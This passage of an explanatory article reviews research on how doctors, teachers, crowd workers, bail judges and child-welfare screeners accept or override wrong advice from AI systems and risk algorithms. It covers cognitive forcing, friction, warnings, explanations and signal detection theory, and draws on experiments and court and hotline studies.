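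Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this may not be specific to automation, because wrong information from any source has the same effect. A doctor who reads "suspected pneumonia" in a referral letter may also stop looking for a blood clot in the lung. Older research on diagnostic suggestions offers some support for this. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review on Alzheimer's disease, cites an experiment in which doctors accepted correct suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones.

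Qazi's first trial can't answer the objection, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. It also can't show that wrong advice did more harm than no advice, because the comparison group got error-free advice, according to the trial's abstract and registry entry. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk, Qazi nevertheless says that accuracy dropped by 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians". That drop combines the harm from being misled with the loss of the help that good advice would have given.

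The second part could be large. The same summary reports a gain of 27.5 points in an earlier trial, apparently *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which tested whether 60 AI-trained doctors reasoned better with access to a language model. That gain is almost the same as the 28 points by which wrong advice seems to have lowered scores per flawed case. If the two trials were comparable, doctors with wrong advice would have done about as well as doctors with none. But the cases could differ in difficulty, so on this evidence the harm from being misled might be anywhere from zero to most of the effect.

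In other experiments, which did measure how doctors perform alone, wrong advice was worse than none. Schlicker's participants were less accurate with wrong advice than on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. Jussupow and colleagues cite a similar 2003 result for electrocardiograms. So wrong advice can mislead doctors as well as fail to help them, but none of these comparisons involved a human adviser.

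To settle the matter, a trial would need a group that gets the same wrong diagnosis, in the same words, from a colleague.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice with correct AI advice | The total cost of an error in the advice |
| Wrong AI advice with no advice | The harm from being misled |
| Wrong AI advice with the same wrong advice from a colleague | The part that is due to the source being a machine |

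The trial should also include correct advice from a colleague. Doctors might give more weight to an AI whether it is right or wrong, in which case they would lose more from its errors but also gain more from its correct answers. The group without advice has a precedent in Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, who compared doctors using a language model with doctors using only conventional resources. The missing piece is the colleague. (Outside medicine, some experiments have varied only whether the same advice carries the label "AI".)

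The objection is a good one, but it concerns why doctors defer, not whether they do. A doctor who gives a wrong output more weight than the evidence warrants is a poor safeguard against it, even if she would have deferred to a colleague too. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If any confident suggestion has this effect, a course on the weaknesses of AI would not address the cause, and it would make more sense to change when doctors see the suggestion.

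### Does it help to answer first?

Cognitive forcing, in its most common form, makes doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The idea draws on older work about diagnostic error, including a 2003 paper by Pat Croskerry on how doctors can minimise mistakes in their thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and reported that it can reduce overreliance.

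*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The researchers had expected this of laypeople, but not so clearly of experienced clinicians.

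The heart-sound experiment is the strongest evidence against having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that people who answered first would be better at overriding a failing AI. The groups did not differ overall, and in the last block those who answered first did worse. They got 52.1% right after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 64.6% for those who saw it from the start. Answering first didn't help people notice that the AI was failing either, as three people in each group mentioned it unprompted.

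It is safer to conclude that answering first failed to produce the benefit the researchers had predicted than that it does harm. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people and their scores varied a lot. A simple t-test on the two averages for the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09. The mismatched pictures in that block may also have affected the groups differently.

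It makes sense that answering first failed, because it ensures that a doctor has an opinion but doesn't make her keep it. Participants in the last block changed some of their initial written answers, and their final answers were less accurate. The AI's errors may have been more persuasive in this order. Because it was always wrong and there were only two options, its answer differed from theirs whenever they were right and matched whenever they were wrong. Nobody told them the correct answers, so a person who trusted the advertised 96% would have had good reason to think that her hearing was at fault.

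This may also explain why the Columbia result is in the opposite direction. Answering first should help doctors who would otherwise adopt the AI's view without forming their own. It should help much less when doctors have a view but lack the confidence to defend it. This was probably true of many heart-sound participants, since nearly half reported no professional experience. A trial with experienced cardiologists might have a different result.

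The technique also takes time. If doctors have to make a full diagnosis before they see the AI's, the AI saves them very little work, and a hospital that bought it to get through more patients will be tempted to drop the requirement. Doctors in a hurry can also comply by clicking any answer. However, Schlicker and colleagues point out that regular independent diagnosis may help doctors keep their skills, a benefit that a 40-sound experiment would not detect.

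On balance, the medical evidence doesn't justify relying on cognitive forcing alone. When a doctor's first answer differs from the AI's, a hospital could, for example, send the case to another doctor instead of asking the same doctor to reconsider with the AI's answer in front of her. None of these experiments tested that approach.

The first answers are also useful as data. Suppose that doctors working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's accuracy is a, the two disagree in a share of cases equal to

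0.75 × (1 − a) + 0.25 × a

| AI accuracy | Cases in which the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 75% |

When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, a doctor who hears ten sounds can expect to disagree with it four or five times instead of three, and is unlikely to notice the difference. Across the 240 sounds that 24 doctors classified in each block, disagreements would rise from about 72 to 108, far more than chance would explain. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such malfunctions. But a hospital can count these disagreements only if it records what its doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer.

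## Teachers, annotators and volunteers correcting a machine

None of the medical trials compared an AI's mistake with the same mistake from a colleague, but some experiments outside medicine have. Others have varied how much work a correction takes, or what people know about the machine's errors. Most use simple tasks, which help isolate one feature of the review step but make it harder to know how much that feature would matter in an office.

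### A wrong mark from a colleague or from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested how the supposed source of a mark affected the way 1,339 working teachers in Greece corrected it. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in her own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that was said to come from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The mark was three points too low for work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and three points too high for work with one, which deserved a 2. Each teacher then entered her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

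| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too generous | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it, and press accounts of this experiment say the AI label made the gap 22% larger. That figure is the 0.300 in the first row divided by the 1.384 for a colleague's mark. The 0.300 is adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The simple averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%.

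The 22% also isn't a fall in the number of teachers who corrected the mark, because the experiment's main measure was distance from the fair mark. The same average distance could come from fewer corrections or from smaller ones. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one researcher's university, says that the label reduced the "likelihood of correction".

The harsh mark was three points too low. Teachers gave back an average of about 1.6 points when it came from a colleague and 1.4 when it came from an AI. Most of the remaining error therefore had nothing to do with machines, as the news site Silicon Canals points out in its analysis of the paper. Teachers could work out the fair mark in one step from a list of five ticks and crosses, yet they still missed it by well over a point on average. Some might have missed it even without a suggestion, but the study had no unaided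 group to test this.

This partly supports the objection that wrong advice misleads people whatever its source. People had somewhat more trouble correcting a harsh mark from a machine than one from a colleague, but they had trouble with both.

The label made no detectable difference for generous marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both kinds of mark together, they report that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

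Rigissa Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, responsibility, intent and reasoning after entering their marks, so those who had let a mark stand had a reason to rate the grader highly. The paper attributes about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility, which total more than 100% because they overlap. It also reports that teachers thought human graders more able than AI ones even when the marks were harsh, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the AI's greater perceived ability.

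These teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". But an average can't show whether the distrustful teachers were the ones who deferred. The label had a significant effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and no significant effect on their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these estimates overlap, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

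### When correcting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. In it, 2,784 American crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a suggested value "according to the AI", and the workers judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. After three opening tables, everyone saw seven more, four of them with a wrong suggestion.

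Half of the participants could reject a suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type missed more of the wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that allowed for participants' characteristics.

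It's possible to go a little further with the numbers. If the extra work lowers the catch rate by x percentage points and the false override rate by y, then with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, accuracy changes by

(3y − 4x) / 7

For accuracy to stay the same, the false override rate must fall by a third more than the catch rate, for example by four points when the catch rate falls by three. In an office that handles 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, reviewers would then miss one or two more errors but introduce 38 fewer. So when most outputs are correct, a little friction could reduce total errors, even though it makes reviewers worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

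That calculation probably overstates the benefit of friction. These participants rejected many correct suggestions, and a trained reviewer who seldom does that has little to gain from being slowed down. Only 21% of participants accepted the correct suggestion for a table from BlackBerry, because recognising it as correct required knowing an accounting rule. Only three of the seven suggestions were correct, so this one has a large influence on the false override rate. Missed errors may also do more harm than correct outputs that reviewers spoil. Typing in a value is an unusual form of friction because it makes people look for the right number, so someone who wrongly suspects an error may discover that there isn't one. A box for written reasons might not have that benefit.

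Beck and colleagues propose having one group only judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. Rejecting a suggestion is then no more work for the first group than accepting it.

The kind of error mattered far more than the effort of correcting it. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

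Half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they then performed. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% didn't meaningfully help either, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already doing their best. Managers couldn't use timing to find the mistakes, since people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the screens they got right and on those they got wrong.

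### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains how people's behaviour can change while their accuracy stays the same. Accuracy depends on both sensitivity and threshold, which the theory measures separately. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart. The threshold, also called the criterion, is how much evidence they need before saying yes.

Suppose two examiners each compare 100 pairs of fingerprints, and half of the pairs really match.

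| | Cautious examiner | Less cautious examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches identified, out of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| False matches declared, out of 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

Let H be the share of real matches that an examiner identifies and F the share of non-matching pairs that she calls a match. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are then

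d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Both examiners have a sensitivity of about 1.53, so they are equally good at telling fingerprints apart. The cautious examiner's threshold is +0.51 and the other's is −0.51. If each false match leads to an arrest, the less cautious examiner causes four times as many wrongful arrests, although the two would score the same on a test of accuracy.

The recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* lowered people's threshold in this way, so a buyer who compared the interfaces only on accuracy would think they were interchangeable.

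A reviewer's threshold for overriding is how suspicious she must be before she rejects an output. Having to type in a value seems to have raised this threshold for Beck's participants, since they rejected fewer suggestions of both kinds.

The best threshold depends on how good the machine is, as a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes clear. It covers people who form their own answer and then see the machine's. Let p be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. When she is wrong and the AI is right, she takes its advice in a share h of cases, and when she is right and it is wrong, in a share f. Her final accuracy is

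p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × a × h

The first term covers cases where she and the AI are both right, the second those where she rightly keeps her own answer, and the third those where the AI corrects her. The table applies the formula to a person who is 70% accurate alone. It assumes that there are only two possible answers and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| How she responds when the AI disagrees | AI is 80% accurate | AI is 50% accurate |
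|---|---|---|
| Takes 60% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Takes 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Takes 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| A second person, who has seen neither answer, decides | 82.6% | 70.0% |

The people in the top two rows are equally sensitive and differ only in their threshold. Someone who is easy to persuade has an advantage when the AI is good, but when it is no better than chance, she does slightly worse than she would alone. She can't pick the right threshold unless she knows how accurate the AI is, and the doctors who listened to heart sounds mostly didn't notice when its accuracy changed.

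The person in the third row is a poor judge of advice. With the 80% accurate AI, she would do worse than the AI alone, and with the worse AI, she would do worse than she would unaided. She would do better if a second person settled every disagreement between her and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* compares advice-taking with a similar arrangement, in which people and the AI form their judgments independently. Settling disagreements this way doesn't depend on anyone's ability to resist persuasive advice, but it requires a second person in 38% of cases with the better AI and in half with the worse one.

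### Large errors

A review step is most valuable when it catches the worst errors. Suppose nine predictions are each off by 2 points and a tenth is off by 20, so the average error is 3.8. Completely fixing one of the small errors reduces the average to 3.6, while fixing the large one reduces it to 1.8.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that large errors were not the easiest to notice. In their online experiment, 292 participants did a prediction task and chose whether to get a recommendation from an algorithm or another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation as it was, and others could adjust it.

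In a study by Sele and Chugunova, participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser 66% of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust the algorithm's recommendations. But people were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. The researchers conclude that the chance to intervene made people more willing to use the algorithm and made the resulting decisions less accurate.

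One possible reason is that the cases an algorithm gets badly wrong are often unusual, so people don't know the right answer either and can't see that the prediction is far from it. This would make the result less likely among specialists, and the pathologists who estimated tumour cells did move less towards the AI when its estimates were poor. In a summary of their study for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is and whether she can examine the information behind the recommendation.

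If staff or customers accept an algorithm more readily because a person can change its output, an organisation benefits from having a review step even if the reviewers catch no errors.

### Warnings about errors

Many organisations tell reviewers that the machine makes mistakes, because it is easy to do. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested whether such warnings work in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill by judging which colour was more common. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation beside the image, then 25 more without it. Ten of the first 60 samples were of a type that the AI always got wrong, in which one colour had a 60 to 40 majority.

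The table shows how often participants misclassified that type of sample. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (175 students)** | | |
| "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
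| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2 (198 online participants)** | | |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3 (243 online participants)** | | |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials, once the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy. But the difference between 13% and 20% was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the wording matters.

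A general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, with the same warning and task, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Averaging the two would suggest a modest benefit, but the results are too far apart to tell an employer how large an effect to expect.

The unassisted group in the third experiment got 96% of these samples right, so participants could do the task with the evidence they had. Those who had the AI still followed its mistakes about a third of the time. The effort of checking can't justify this deference, since checking took only a look at the image. Across all 60 samples, people without the AI made about two mistakes each and people with it made nearly four.

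In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning kept making its mistakes after it was removed. They misclassified 24% of the critical samples on their own, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute say that the warning protected people, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the group without AI. However, they report no significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups either, so the protection is uncertain. The carry-over is a problem for any employer that tests a tool against the independent judgment of staff who have used it for months, since they may have learned its errors.

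People deferred to the AI even though they didn't think it was perfect. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group's estimate. A reviewer who knows how often a machine fails still doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong. Megalokonomou told Monash something similar, that people need to learn how and when their own judgment is likely to fail.

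### Explanations

Explanations have had mixed results so far, though they should help where warnings can't, because they give the reviewer something to check in the individual case. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

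Signal detection theory suggests why. An explanation that exposes a flaw in the machine's reasoning improves the reviewer's sensitivity, her ability to tell right advice from wrong. But one that only makes the output sound more convincing lowers her threshold for accepting advice, so she accepts more of both. Beck and colleagues mention a study in which misleading explanations reduced performance even when the advice was correct.

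Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos developed cognitive forcing for AI advice because explanations alone weren't enough to make people think. In their 2021 experiment, 199 participants worked with ordinary explanations, with one of three forcing designs, or without AI. In the forcing designs, people decided before seeing the AI's answer, saw it only if they asked, or had to wait for it. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations alone, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who chooses the review screen that staff prefer might pick the least effective one.

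### Specialists, sceptics and crowd workers

West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. Cadets differ from the public in age, selection and training, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the gap.

About 1,200 of Beck's participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, because they missed fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. This link remained after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They point out that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may be poor judges of their own systems' output. Staffing a review team with sceptics on this basis would be risky, though, because more than half of the suggestions in the task were wrong. In an office where 5% are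 wrong, the correct outputs that sceptics reject could easily outnumber the extra errors they catch.

Most of these results come from people who were new to the task. Beck's participants were paid £1.95 and needed accounting knowledge that few of them had. Vicente and Matute's students diagnosed a fictitious disease. A 2025 survey of the research found weaker automation bias when experts did the kind of task they normally do, which is consistent with people resisting advice better when they have their own evidence and experience. Caseworkers and underwriters may therefore accept wrong outputs less often than the crowd workers in these experiments did.

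But weaker bias can still be substantial. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment missed over half of the wrong suggestions. The Greek teachers marked work in their own subject, with the answers already checked for them. Their task was artificial in other ways, since each gave only one mark and no real student depended on it. They also weren't typical of their profession. According to Silicon Canals, 8% had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of Greek schoolteachers, and their average age was 49 rather than 40.

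Crowd workers could also do better than professionals. Each person spent a few minutes on Beck's seven tables, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too short for tiredness to show. A professional knows more but may be on her two hundredth case of the week, and most of the earlier ones will have needed no correction.

### What each feature changed

The effects below use different scales and can't be ranked precisely.

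| Feature of the review | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a harsh mark | Teachers' marks were further from the fair one | 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10 |
| AI label on a generous mark | No detectable change | – |
| Having to type in the right value | Fewer rejections of both wrong and correct suggestions | Accuracy 68% instead of 66%, or no change after adjustment |
| Knowledge needed to spot the error | Catch rate | 82% for wrong digits, 31% for broken rules |
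| Size of the error | People intervened less on the least accurate recommendations | Direction only |
| Showing a recommendation | People needed less evidence to reach a conclusion | Similar accuracy |
| General warning about AI errors | Fewer wrong recommendations followed | From 30% to 17% in one experiment, from 35% to 32% in the next |
| Adding explanations | No significant change on average | – |

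The largest difference in the table, 51 percentage points, is between two kinds of error. Participants caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the errors that required them to apply a rule. The buttons and pay were the same for both, so the difference has little to do with how the screen presents the choice. A better label or a fairer pair of buttons can change how readily reviewers reject an output, but reviewers also need to know what a correct output looks like.

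## Judges and child-protection workers who do overrule the score

Bail judges and child-protection workers know their field, and they often overrule algorithms. In one large American city, judges released more than half of the people an algorithm recommended detaining. It is much harder to find out whether their decisions were better than the algorithm's.

### How a risk score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant before trial on a promise to return, require regular check-ins, set money bail or keep him in jail. In many courts, the judge also sees a risk assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

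Most of these tools are simple. From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky used a list of questions, each worth a fixed number of points. According to the Minneapolis Fed, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a newer tool that more than 40 counties use, the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up nine risk factors.

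Albright distinguishes the algorithm's prediction from the recommendation based on it, which people usually lump together as "the algorithm". A score of 12 is a prediction, while "Do not set money bail for anyone below 14" is a recommendation that required somebody to decide how much risk was acceptable. A judge who overrides the recommendation may think the score understates the defendant's risk, or she may accept the score but disagree with the cutoff.

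Researchers also count overrides in different ways. In Kentucky, a judge departed from the recommendation if she set money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant. Other studies look at whether the defendant got out of jail. If a judge sets bail at $5,000 for a man who has $200, he stays in jail, and such a study counts this as overriding a recommendation to release him, whatever the judge intended.

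### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

In June 2011, a Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still require money bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases.

Stevenson's main result was that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said.

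Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4. The 4-point rise is also much smaller than the 13-point drop in defendants who had to post bail, likely in part because many of the people spared bail would have found the money anyway. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and arrests before trial rose with the extra releases.

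Judges did respond to the recommendations. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels before June 2011, and the state calculated them the same way afterwards. The recommendation was new and covered only cases below the high-risk cutoff, so Albright uses the high-risk cases as a comparison group. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases.

Some of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. To estimate how often judges already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. A sudden change in bail decisions at this boundary shows that judges were using the level, and they seem to have used it in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation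 alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for cases near the high-risk cutoff.

A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that they were low-risk, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can point out that the legislature recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess include this kind of consequence in their model of recommendations, and here it worked in the defendant's favour. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since court records don't show what judges were afraid of. Judges might also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted and tried to comply, at least for a while.

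### Sixty-two judges in one city

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). The paper covers 37,855 cases, involving 27,503 defendants and 62 judges, in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The study period runs from October 2016 to March 2020, when the city temporarily stopped using its algorithm because of the pandemic.

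Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also gave a recommendation, the factors behind the scores, and some information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. The judge usually decided based on this report. The hearing that followed was by video and generally took less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

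Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, slightly more overrides put people in jail than let people out.

The judges gave the advice some weight, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain.

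A judge may override a recommendation to detain without thinking the score is wrong. The study's averages imply that roughly 30% of the people released against the recommendation missed court or were arrested, compared with about 15% of those released in line with it. The first group was riskier, as the algorithm predicted, but about 70% of them attended court and were not arrested. It is a policy question how many people a city should jail to prevent the missed court dates and arrests among the other 30%.

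### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they can't directly check whether the judge was right to detain him. Employers similarly can't observe how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

Missing outcomes can make a study worthless. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the algorithm would have done on its own. It would have released some people whom the judges detained, and there is no record of how those people would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues tried filling the gap with extreme assumptions. Up to 98% of the judges do worse than the algorithm if every detained person would have behaved well, but none do if every one of them would have offended.

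Their solution relies on the court's rota. A defendant's judge depends on who is on shift, so defendants who arrive at a similar time are assigned more or less at random, and each judge gets a similar mix of people. But the judges differ a lot in strictness, with release rates from just above 70% to over 95%.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of her defendants and 12% of those released misbehave, while another releases 90% and 13% misbehave. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of how many would misbehave if everyone were released, including the people both judges would detain. Angelova and colleagues drew such a line through all 62 judges and got 14.7%. When they repeated this for only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, they got 13.8%, which is an estimate of how many would have misbehaved if the city had always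 followed the algorithm.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest scores. Let M be the share of the judge's released defendants who misbehave, r her release rate, and A(r) the share who would misbehave if the algorithm released the same number of people. The effect of her discretion is

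M − A(r)

A positive number means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest but wants fewer people in jail gets zero. The measure therefore counts errors in judging people's risk but not disagreements about how strict the city should be.

On average, the misconduct rate among people released was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, a 15% increase. In 1,000 cases with about 830 releases, that is 20 more people who missed court or were arrested. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of people at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. The published version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), keeps the 90% estimate.

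These figures are shares of judges, not of overrides, so they don't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes. They also depend on the straight line, but a more flexible curve gave similar results, and the method extrapolates only slightly beyond the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone. A more basic limitation is that the study counts an arrest as misconduct. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, and the algorithm was trained on such arrests too.

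### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for people with similar scores. Their override rates, years of experience and politics would therefore not have identified them. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

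Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to better warning signs, such as a pretrial officer's note that a defendant seemed to be a danger to others. In a survey about money bail decisions, the weaker judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

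The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. These extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct rates.

A court would struggle to limit overrides to the judges who override well, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them, even with more than three years of data. Banning all overrides would, by these estimates, reduce misconduct on average, but it would also prevent the overrides of judges who improve on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to focus on the information that helps, but nobody has yet tested this on these judges.

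### A child-abuse hotline with a faulty score

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have information that a bail judge lacks, because they talk to the person who is worried about the child. They must decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate, or screen it out.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its call screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It combines county records, such as earlier child-welfare cases and time in jail, into a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means that the child is more likely to be removed from home within two years. The call screener sees the score after taking down the report and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. For most scores, they are free to use their own judgment. The highest scores trigger an investigation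 by default, which a supervisor can waive.

For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault made it miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and reported the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They had a very rare chance to see how professionals responded to real errors in a working system without knowing that their responses would be studied.

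Staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Their decisions also changed once they had the tool, so they were paying attention to it.

A screener who never looked at the score and decided only from the call and the family's file would still agree with correct scores more often than with faulty ones, because correct scores reflect the same facts she has read. She would seem to be catching errors without having looked for any. The staff in Allegheny did respond to the tool, however, so they were probably combining the score with what they already knew and giving it less weight when it clashed with the other evidence.

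Reviewers can correctly overrule a wrong score without noticing the fault that caused it, but only if they have information that does not pass through the broken part of the system. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. If a fault had affected the records as well, they would have had only the caller's account.

The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to a particular child. The outcome measure, removal, has a problem too. A child is normally removed only after the agency has investigated, so screening decisions affect which removals happen and therefore the data available for judging the score.

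### What the hotline's staff said

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), examined four years of the hotline's decisions. With the staff's decisions, the gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9%. It would have been 20% if the county had followed the score alone.

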